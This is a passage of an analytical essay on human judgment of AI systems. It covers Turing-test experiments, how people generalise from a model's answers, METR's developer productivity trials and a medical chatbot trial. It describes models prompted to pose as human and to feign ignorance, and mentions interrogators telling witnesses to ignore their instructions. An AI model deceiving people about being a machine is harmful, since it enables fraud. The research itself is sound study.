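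Nobody coached the human witnesses or told them which manner wins, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen took the short prompt's failure as a sign that the models, though able to appear human, may be worse at working out what that would take. Someone who used GPT-4.5 only with the short prompt would have missed an ability that one page of instructions brings out.

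### What the interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the conversations by what the interrogator had tried. A game could fall into several categories.

| What the interrogator did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked outright whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the surroundings, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
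| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Only about one game in eight contained the kind of question Turing and Dennett had in mind. In the other games, interrogators mostly chatted, as they would in cooperative use, even though the adversarial format left them free to probe.

ELIZA's results show how much interrogators left untried. Dennett's argument applies to ELIZA better than to any modern model, since one question like the one about the piano would usually expose it. Yet it won 23 per cent of its games. In some of those games, interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had learned from modern chatbots to expect machines to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA was too crude to be either, so they took it for a bad-tempered person.

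Two rarer approaches were associated with more accurate verdicts. Some interrogators said something strange, such as a nonsense word or a burst of random keys. Others tried to override the model's instructions by telling it to ignore them, which people also do to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Both may work because a model's training data contains many ordinary conversations to imitate, but fewer examples of how people react to gibberish. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because so much of the text that models learn from describes falling in love or standing in the wind.

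But the interrogators chose their own strategies, so the differences in accuracy do not prove that some strategies work better than others. In an invented example, skilled interrogators play 50 games and get 70 per cent right, while others play 150 and get 40 per cent right, and nothing they say affects their accuracy. The skilled ones make a strange remark in 20 of their games and the others in 10 of theirs. Interrogators are then right in 60 per cent of the games with a strange remark and about 45 per cent of the rest, only because skilled interrogators played a larger share of the games with one.

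There are signs of this in the real data. Undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific players did, and they were more accurate overall. Something besides their choice of questions must have helped, because they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, including the ones both groups used. They shared a campus with the human witness and could tell whether a stranger knew the current slang or the places to eat lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69 per cent of games.

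Suspicion may also prompt an override command, rather than result from it, if an interrogator types the command to confirm what they already suspect about a witness. Jones and Bergen thought the same of direct accusations in their 2023 game, which tended to come just before a correct verdict but probably did not cause it. To find out whether particular questions lead to correct verdicts, an experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen players which questions to ask.

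The usefulness of a question also seems to change over time. In 2023, asking about human experiences and switching to a language other than English were among the approaches associated with accurate verdicts. In the later experiment, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective approaches. Practice and knowledge of language models each helped interrogators a little in 2023, but in the later games neither knowledge of the models nor frequent chatbot use made a reliable difference. The two experiments had different formats, players and models, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use chatbots every day become good at spotting them.

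### Fifteen minutes, and no limit at all

Four replies per witness give an interrogator little evidence. To test whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which 205 Prolific players had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

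Llama is the best comparison, because the model, the prompt and the source of players stayed the same. Among Prolific players, its win rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute games to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute games. If the extra time made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in nine, so it is weak evidence that more time helped interrogators. At most it helped a little, and they still did no better than chance. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent to GPT-5's 59 per cent is even weaker evidence, because the model changed as well.

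An experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, in a paper revised in August 2026, had a very different result. They followed Turing's instructions closely, set no limit on the length of the conversation, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified it correctly. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, to provide the baseline his criterion calls for. The verdicts in that game split 16 to 21, about what guessing would produce.

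The two experiments differed in setting, prompt and model as well as in time, so they do not show that anyone with enough time can find the machine. The first experiment's own results show that the prompt alone can make a large difference, and much of the gap between the two headline results disappears when the persona is removed. The first experiment's nearest equivalent to the second is GPT-4o with the short prompt, which interrogators identified 79 per cent of the time in five minutes.

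Luck is a poor explanation for the remaining difference, between 79 and 97 per cent. If the true rate had been 79 per cent, a group of 37 would have done as well as Temtsin's only about twice in a thousand tries. Unlimited time may have contributed, as may the setting, the people and differences between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Tripling the length of games to fifteen minutes barely changed Llama's win rate, which casts doubt on time as the only explanation. An experiment that gave GPT-4-Turbo the persona prompt in an untimed game, and the short prompt in a timed one, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of time.

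Extra time helps interrogators only if they use it to ask revealing questions, and however long strangers talk, they have no question as decisive as those that acquaintances can ask. Wellyanto and colleagues studied a harder game in which the machine had to imitate one of the researchers, and the interrogators knew that researcher. They had to forbid questions such as what the interrogator had given the researcher for a birthday, because one such question would have ended the game at once.

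### Machines as judges, and judges who cannot ask

Language models make poor interrogators too. *When machines judge humanness* describes an experiment in which seven models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each asked a hidden witness up to ten questions. The witness was either a person or another model instructed to pass as human. The interrogators recognised a machine in only three games.

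Reports disagree about how many games the three detections came from. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gives 238, while Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives 98. The detection rate should be based on 98, because the 238 games include those with a human witness, in which there was no machine to detect. Müller reports that 20 people served as witnesses. If all seven judges questioned each of them, that makes 140 games and leaves 98, which matches seven judges questioning seven models under two sets of instructions. Müller's other figures are consistent with this total, as judges detected the model in 6.1 per cent of games with minimal instructions (three of 49) and in none with detailed instructions. The overall detection rate is therefore about 3 per cent.

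On average, the judges gave the machines an 88 per cent chance of being human and the actual humans only 78 per cent. A general readiness to call witnesses human therefore can't fully explain why the judges caught so few machines, since it wouldn't make the machines seem more human than the humans. The judges also had enough time, as the games with human witnesses lasted nearly 19 minutes on average. They asked mostly about feelings, memories and behaviour, and the main reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned the authenticity of the witness's personality and emotions. Human interrogators favour the same subjects, and a model with a persona has plenty to say about them. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may ask shrewder questions.

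Most people who encounter a machine posing as a person online never ask it questions and only read what it has written to someone else. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, gave people and language models transcripts of earlier Turing tests and asked them to pick out the machines. Both groups were less accurate than the original interrogators and scored below chance overall. Asking one's own questions, even mediocre ones, seems to help in identifying machines.

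Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of ready-made answers, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning pictures and holding a conversation. Human judges, 1,916 in all, then took 72,191 tests, each time saying whether a person or a machine had produced the response they saw. In a 2025 manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges recognised human contributions to conversations 66 per cent of the time and machine contributions 47 per cent of the time. The average is 56.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

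Simple programs trained to tell humans from machines did far better than the human judges. The text therefore contained enough evidence to identify many of the machines, but people failed to use it. AI specialists did better than other judges, which fits this, although there were only 33 of them. The conversations came from models such as Blenderbot and ChatGPT-3.5, many of which are now old.

The same study has the most direct evidence on how imitation relates to capability. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and its scores on conventional performance measures. Blenderbot was a slightly better imitator than ChatGPT-3.5. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, judges called the conversation human 67 per cent of the time, a little more often than they did for conversations between two people.

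### What a pass measures

An interrogator in a three-party game compares the witnesses with her own ideas of how people and machines write, rather than with how people actually write. GPT-4.5 could beat real people because its persona fitted her idea of human writing better than they did, and her idea of machine writing less well. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators cited typing style, the flow of the conversation and gut feeling far more often than knowledge or reasoning.

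A pass can reflect a real capability, not just simple tricks. Spelling mistakes do help. In 2023, when Jones and Bergen varied only the number of errors that a prompt asked for, more errors generally brought more passes. But ELIZA's rudeness was also a trick of a kind, and ELIZA lost three games out of four. To win most of its games, a model has to stay in character through questions nobody could have scripted, while competing with a person who only has to be honest. This capability is worrying because it could be used for fraud. The persona prompt shows that these models have had it since at least 2025, but a person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter would never see it.

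It is hard to infer anything from an imitation game beyond whether the machine can pass as human. Dennett expected a few hard questions to reveal what a machine could not do, but with a language model they often reveal that it can do more than a person could. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that any AI should know. To pass such a question, a model has to feign ignorance, as Turing's witness did with the sum. The best prompt of 2023 therefore told GPT-4 that it was bad at mathematics and knew little about most things.

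A win rate in an imitation game, high or low, therefore does not measure how well a system does other tasks. Under the short prompt, GPT-4o's win rate was two points below ELIZA's, though GPT-4o could answer many questions that ELIZA could not parse. If an interrogator in an imitation game gave the property manager's chatbot a lease, the chatbot would do best to say that it had never understood legal documents. It would lose if it took two seconds to give the correct break date, counted in working days, because so fast an answer would show that it was a machine.

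## How people generalise from a few exchanges, and whether experience corrects them

The property manager has watched her chatbot find several hundred break dates. Now a partner in the firm asks whether it could also work out what each tenant owes towards the upkeep of a shared building. She has never tried that, but the service charge clauses look no harder to her than the notice clauses, so she says it probably could.

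Nobody can try a chatbot on every task before relying on it, so everyone makes guesses like hers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind them the human generalisation function. Write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. Once she has seen how the model answered some other question, x′, her belief becomes b(x | x′, f), and the change is

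Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

If the manager first thought the chatbot had a 60 per cent chance of getting a service charge right, and raised that to 75 per cent after seeing it handle a break clause, Δ is 0.15. If she had only seen it answer a question about a television sitcom, Δ would probably be zero. The function describes how people change their estimates, whether or not the change is justified.

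These beliefs matter because they decide which questions the model receives. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions:

accuracy on a benchmark = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

Here p(x) is the share of the set that question *x* makes up, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. When people choose the questions, p(x) gives way to a distribution that depends on the model itself:

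accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

A better model raises t. It may also change h, because people who have seen it do well ask it questions they would not have asked a weaker one.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, and Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Model 2 is right wherever Model 1 is right, so it does at least as well on any fixed test.

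Suppose a user has 100 questions, of which 60 are arithmetic, 30 single-variable calculus and 10 multivariable calculus. She tries Model 1 on some calculus, sees it fail, and then gives it only arithmetic. Later she sees Model 2 solve a multivariable problem. Any person who could do that could also do the easier questions, so she gives Model 2 all 100.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers if given all 100 questions | 60 | 70 |
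| Questions the user hands over | 60 | 100 |
| Share of those answered correctly | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong answers she receives | 0 | 30 |

Whether she is worse off with Model 2 depends on how much a mistake harms her. Percentages alone can't settle this, because they would favour a user who asked one easy question and then stopped. If a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −*c*, and a question she keeps for herself as 0, Model 1 totals 60 and Model 2 totals 70 − 30*c*. Model 2 is therefore worse for her if a mistake does more than a third as much harm as a correct answer does good.

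Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model is right wherever another is, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, there is always some way of choosing questions that makes the better model less accurate in use. The proof shows only that such a way of choosing exists. It could be one that no real person would use, so the researchers had to question people to learn how they actually generalise.

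### What 18,972 judgments show

Researchers recruited people through Prolific and asked them how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name a specific model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. One covered academic and professional subjects such as law, and the other consisted of tasks that had been difficult for language models.

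In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they used more such pairs in the next stage. This saved a great deal of money by collecting fewer uninformative answers, but it means the pairs are not a representative sample of what a user would come across. The survey produced 18,972 examples. For the last 492, which they kept for testing BERT, they collected at least eight people's answers to each pair and used the majority answer.

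BERT distinguished the test pairs that changed people's minds from those that did not with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. A formula that used only whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular, largely because of what the two questions are about.

Vafa and colleagues then ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the model being judged had got the earlier question right and once as if it had got it wrong. BERT predicted an average chance of a change in belief of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and people's survey answers had the same pattern. One pair suggests why. A correct answer to a simple question about colour is unlikely to change people's minds about whether a model can do advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

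This is sound reasoning about people, since someone who fails at easy things usually fails at hard ones too. It also gives failures more influence than successes. When the compliance officer circulates ten wrong dates, each one probably changes his colleagues' minds more than a correct date from the manager would. The manager sees mostly correct answers, which give her little reason to revise her opinion.

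### When a mistake is expensive

To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues needed a score for how well people's expectations match what a model gets right. They used

ℓ(y, b) = y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's belief that it will. When the model is right, the score rises with trust. When it is wrong, the score rises with doubt, and α sets how much more that doubt is worth.

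Each α corresponds to a rule about when to use the model. Suppose it has a probability *p* of being right. Handing the question over (b = 1) earns *p* on average, while keeping it (b = 0) earns α(1 − p). Handing it over is better when

p ≥ α / (1 + α).

With α = 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, which might suit someone who wants ideas for a birthday present. With α = 99 it is 99 per cent, closer to what a solicitor serving a notice would want. The researchers averaged the score over pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible average, so a perfect match scores 1.

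| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent, where Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

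The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the ranking suggests. At 99 per cent the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, on a sample of 500 pairs, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions rather than people's own reports. BERT's only information about each model was whether it had answered the earlier question correctly. GPT-4 answered more of those questions correctly, which raised the predicted trust in its other answers, including the wrong ones. The same could well happen with real users.

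The scoring also hides an advantage of the stronger model because it doesn't reflect how many wrong answers each model gives. At the 99 per cent threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have about answers that were in fact wrong. For GPT-4 and Alpaca alike, the scores imply that people would have given those answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, although GPT-4 gave fewer of them. For example, a strong model might get 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one 60. If users hand over 63 per cent of the questions the strong model will get wrong and 61 per cent of those the weak model will get wrong, they receive about 13 wrong answers from the strong model and 37 from the weak one, yet the weak model gets the better score because its percentage is lower.

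The results suggest that people had little idea which questions a model would get wrong, and that this was about equally true of strong and weak models. They do not show that a cautious user was safer with Alpaca. The models tested are now outdated. Vafa and colleagues thought the generalisation function might change too, as people got to know language models better, and recommended collecting new examples over time.

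### The jagged frontier

Some of the failures in their data look very odd to people. Llama-2 (70B) kept track of the players in a football match as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. It also worked out a quantity in economics but got basic arithmetic wrong. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

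According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the usual term for this unevenness, "jagged technological frontier", in 2023. They used it to describe how GPT-4 did well at some tasks and badly at others that seemed similar. They also found that access to GPT-4 could make management consultants' work worse on tasks that the model did badly.

The test formula for leases, Pr(correct) = σ(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty, helps to explain why a chatbot's mistakes surprise people. It works well for human test-takers because they mostly find the same questions hard. If explaining how a side letter changes a notice period has a difficulty of 1.5, and counting twenty working days on a calendar has a difficulty of −1, a trainee solicitor with an ability of 2 gets the explanation right 62 per cent of the time and the counting right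 95 per cent of the time. A chatbot with the same ability, but with the two difficulties swapped, gets the explanation right 95 per cent of the time and the counting right only 62 per cent of the time. Someone who hears its explanation will conclude that the chatbot is very able and will expect hardly any mistakes in the counting. A more impressive explanation makes this overestimate larger, and a long one raises confidence further, whatever its merits.

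People do seem to reason like this. According to the same 2025 paper, Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, where those ideas do not apply. In the experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still did after seeing evidence to the contrary. They never formed a full picture of its particular strengths and weaknesses.

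A solicitor knows which clauses trainees tend to get wrong, because she has trained some and was once a trainee. This helps her check a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't help her much in deciding which replies to check. She could learn that by recording the chatbot's mistakes, though part of the record would go out of date whenever the firm switched models.

### A trial with experienced developers

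Software developers are a good group for checking whether experience corrects people's beliefs about AI, because they use it heavily and can usually tell when a program doesn't work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran in 2025 with 16 developers. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the jobs, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI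 assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The right-hand column below applies each figure to a job that would take an hour without AI.

| | S | A one-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
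| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The margin of error on the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed. After many hours of work with the tools, their estimate had moved by only four points. The developers had themselves reported how long they spent on each job. But they did each job only once, with or without the tools, and couldn't see from any single job how long it would have taken the other way, so the slowdown appears only when the two groups of jobs are compared.

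The developers' predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with their actual times, whether or not AI was allowed, so they could generally tell which jobs would take longer. But they wrongly expected AI to shorten the jobs. There was some evidence that AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best. The machine-learning experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though the experts knew how the study worked and could earn money for an accurate forecast.

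Practice with Cursor did not clearly help either. Becker and colleagues found no obvious improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, and developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the rest. The researchers warn against relying on these comparisons, which divide 16 people into even smaller groups.

Screen recordings may help explain why the developers felt faster. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. Some said the work took less effort. The developers may have mistaken less effort for less time, although the researchers thought the evidence on this was unclear.

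Becker and colleagues were careful not to generalise from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Someone starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code might well have saved time even with the models used in the trial, which are now long out of date. The trial also showed that skilled people could be wrong about whether AI was speeding up or slowing down their own daily work, and that finding is less dated.

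### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced that the data had become an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. According to METR (2026), ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include no effect.

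The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have ruled out AI for half of their jobs. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back certain jobs for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Another finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put developers off too. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

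METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its figures, because the people and jobs missing from its data are those AI was expected to help most. This is plausible, and METR's conversations with the developers also led it to think that AI was saving them more time than it had a year earlier. But the argument assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because developers misjudged the average effect, though they could still have ranked the jobs correctly. With newer agents, developers would also be unlikely to imagine a difference as large as that between two hours and twenty if it weren't real.

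One way to avoid losing participants who don't want to work without AI is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not measure how either group would have done without AI.

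Surveys also avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on the beliefs in question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported being three times as fast, while three questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can exceed value because AI makes minor jobs quick. A researcher might have AI build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon instead of spending a week on it herself, but she would never have thought the display worth a week's work.

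People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to use it well, or people who expect a lot from AI may use it more. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected their estimates, but it admits that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

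A developer's real gains from AI can also mislead her about her team's gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking developers' work. Across 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. Much of that extra work falls on colleagues, so the developer who wrote the code may never notice it. The data do not come from a controlled experiment, so something other than AI may account for part of the increase.

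### Misjudging the system and misjudging one's own gain

The developers in the 2025 trial may have judged the AI itself correctly. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of what a job required, while leaving out documentation or tests. A developer who believed this could still overestimate the time the AI saved her, if finishing and checking its work took longer than writing her own.

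A belief about gain contains two estimates, one of how a person does with AI and one of how she would do without it. Its error is the difference between their errors:

error in gain = (believed − actual, with AI) − (believed − actual, without AI).

Someone who overestimates her score with AI help and her score alone by the same amount will still judge her gain correctly. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for each. In the study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right, and how many they and ChatGPT would each have got right alone.

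| Questions correct out of 20 | Believed | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 17.74 | 13.65 | +4.09 |
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 | +3.52 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.61 | 9.45 | +2.16 |
| Participant's gain | 4.89 | 3.53 | +1.36 |

The participants thought far too highly of ChatGPT and of their own results with it, but they were much closer on what they had gained. The last two rows are approximate, because the score without ChatGPT comes from 3,543 people in an earlier study. (The 17.74 is not quite clean either. The answers vary so much that a few people must have written numbers above 20. But in two groups where the spread looks normal, the averages were 17.68 and 18.00.)

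A second experiment, with 452 people, included its own comparison group without AI and promised money for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT got 13.31 questions right and believed they had got 17.13, while people without it got 9.71 right and believed they had got 13.62. People overestimated themselves about as much without AI as with it, by almost four questions, although the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology announced the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

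People who overestimate a system therefore don't always overestimate how much they gain from it. The law-test participants overestimated ChatGPT but judged their own gain fairly well, while the developers misjudged theirs by 39 percentage points. The tasks may explain some of this difference. ChatGPT was clearly better than most participants at the logic questions, but the developers were experts who could already do the work well, and any time saved depended on how much checking and repair the AI's code needed.

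### Does knowing about AI help?

Fernandes and colleagues also asked the people who used ChatGPT to rate their own AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI and their ability to use and judge it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in one experiment and 0.20 in the other, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated practical skill with AI was not reliably related to overestimation.

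Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in HIIT's announcement that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A simpler possibility is that people who rate their knowledge of AI highly on a questionnaire also tend to rate their test results highly, in which case the correlation would reflect only their confidence, not their knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little may overrate their AI literacy.

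Most research on the subject has the weakness of relying on self-ratings. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, found 13 scales on which people rate their own ability and only three that test it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI knowledge predicted neither how carefully they used a language model in a science task nor how well they did in it. A workshop improved how they managed their use of the model but barely changed their ratings.

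This leaves open whether knowing a system's weak points would help, as distinct from knowing how language models work or using one every day. Frequent chatbot users were not reliably better interrogators in the imitation games, and the developers' hours with Cursor did not correct their beliefs. Neither group regularly found out when they had been wrong. The property manager could get that feedback by checking twenty of the chatbot's dates, chosen at random, against the leases each month. She would soon have a fair idea of how often it was wrong. To learn how much time it saved her, she would also have to read some leases without it, which by now she may be unwilling to do.

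## What ordinary users fail to draw out of a system

The property manager knows what a break clause is, so she gives her chatbot the right pages and notices when a date looks odd. A tenant may not be able to do either. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the same chatbot how she can get out of her lease. She doesn't mention the side letter that changed her notice period, because she has forgotten it. The chatbot takes "get out" to mean passing the lease to another business and spends most of its reply on that. It then lists four other options, including the break clause, and she can't tell which applies to her. When she asks about the break clause, she gets a sensible answer but follows her brother-in-law's advice instead. If she had pasted in the lease and the letter and asked for the date, the chatbot would have found the right one.

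Cooperative use can therefore hide an ability as well as exaggerate one. Researchers can measure how much it hides by giving the same problem to a model directly and to a person who has the model's help.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and naming every medical condition they thought relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. The conditions a participant named counted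 as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions.

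| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it has the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than any of the chatbot groups. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. Health websites usually put a condition's name at the top of the page, which may have helped the control group.

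The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller when the task was to choose what to do next. The models alone picked the right level of care 56 per cent of the time on average, and people using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users, and guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

### Where the answers went missing

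To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out some of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, either because the model asked or of their own accord. A participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which point towards gallstones. Doctors take a history to get such details, because patients don't know which of their symptoms matter. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

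The models also misread what people told them. Two replies focused on a single irrelevant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although all the participants were in Britain.

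In one example from Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign. The other participant left out this detail, though it was in the scenario, and the model made a dangerous mistake by not asking about it.

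When the model did suggest a relevant condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34 per cent of the time, so participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues tested people who read chatbot explanations and found that they had much the same difficulty in telling good answers from bad.

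Participants also left out correct suggestions altogether. The chance that someone ended with a relevant condition can be written as

Pr(correct) = m · k + (1 − m) · u.

Here *m* is the chance that the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, *k* is the chance that the participant then kept it, and *u* is the chance that the participant named one when the chatbot had not. For GPT-4o, *m* was 0.657 and the total chance of naming a relevant condition was below 0.345. Even if participants never thought of one themselves (*u* = 0), they kept at most 53 per cent of the chatbot's relevant suggestions. If they thought of one in a fifth of the remaining cases (*u* = 0.2), they kept at most 42 per cent. These figures don't show whether participants chose the wrong suggestion or ignored the chatbot because they distrusted it.

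The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) presented the result as a warning that models give inaccurate and inconsistent information. They did so in some conversations, but that is only part of the explanation. The same models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, and they still mentioned one in about two-thirds of the conversations.

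### How far to trust the medical trial

The fall from 94.7 per cent to under 34.5 per cent somewhat exaggerates how much was lost when participants used the models. The models working alone read a complete account written by doctors, and the researchers asked them outright for all the relevant conditions. A participant who asked only what to do about a headache had not asked for a diagnosis. The scoring also favoured long lists, since one match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalised. A model can easily list half a dozen conditions, while most participants named one or two.

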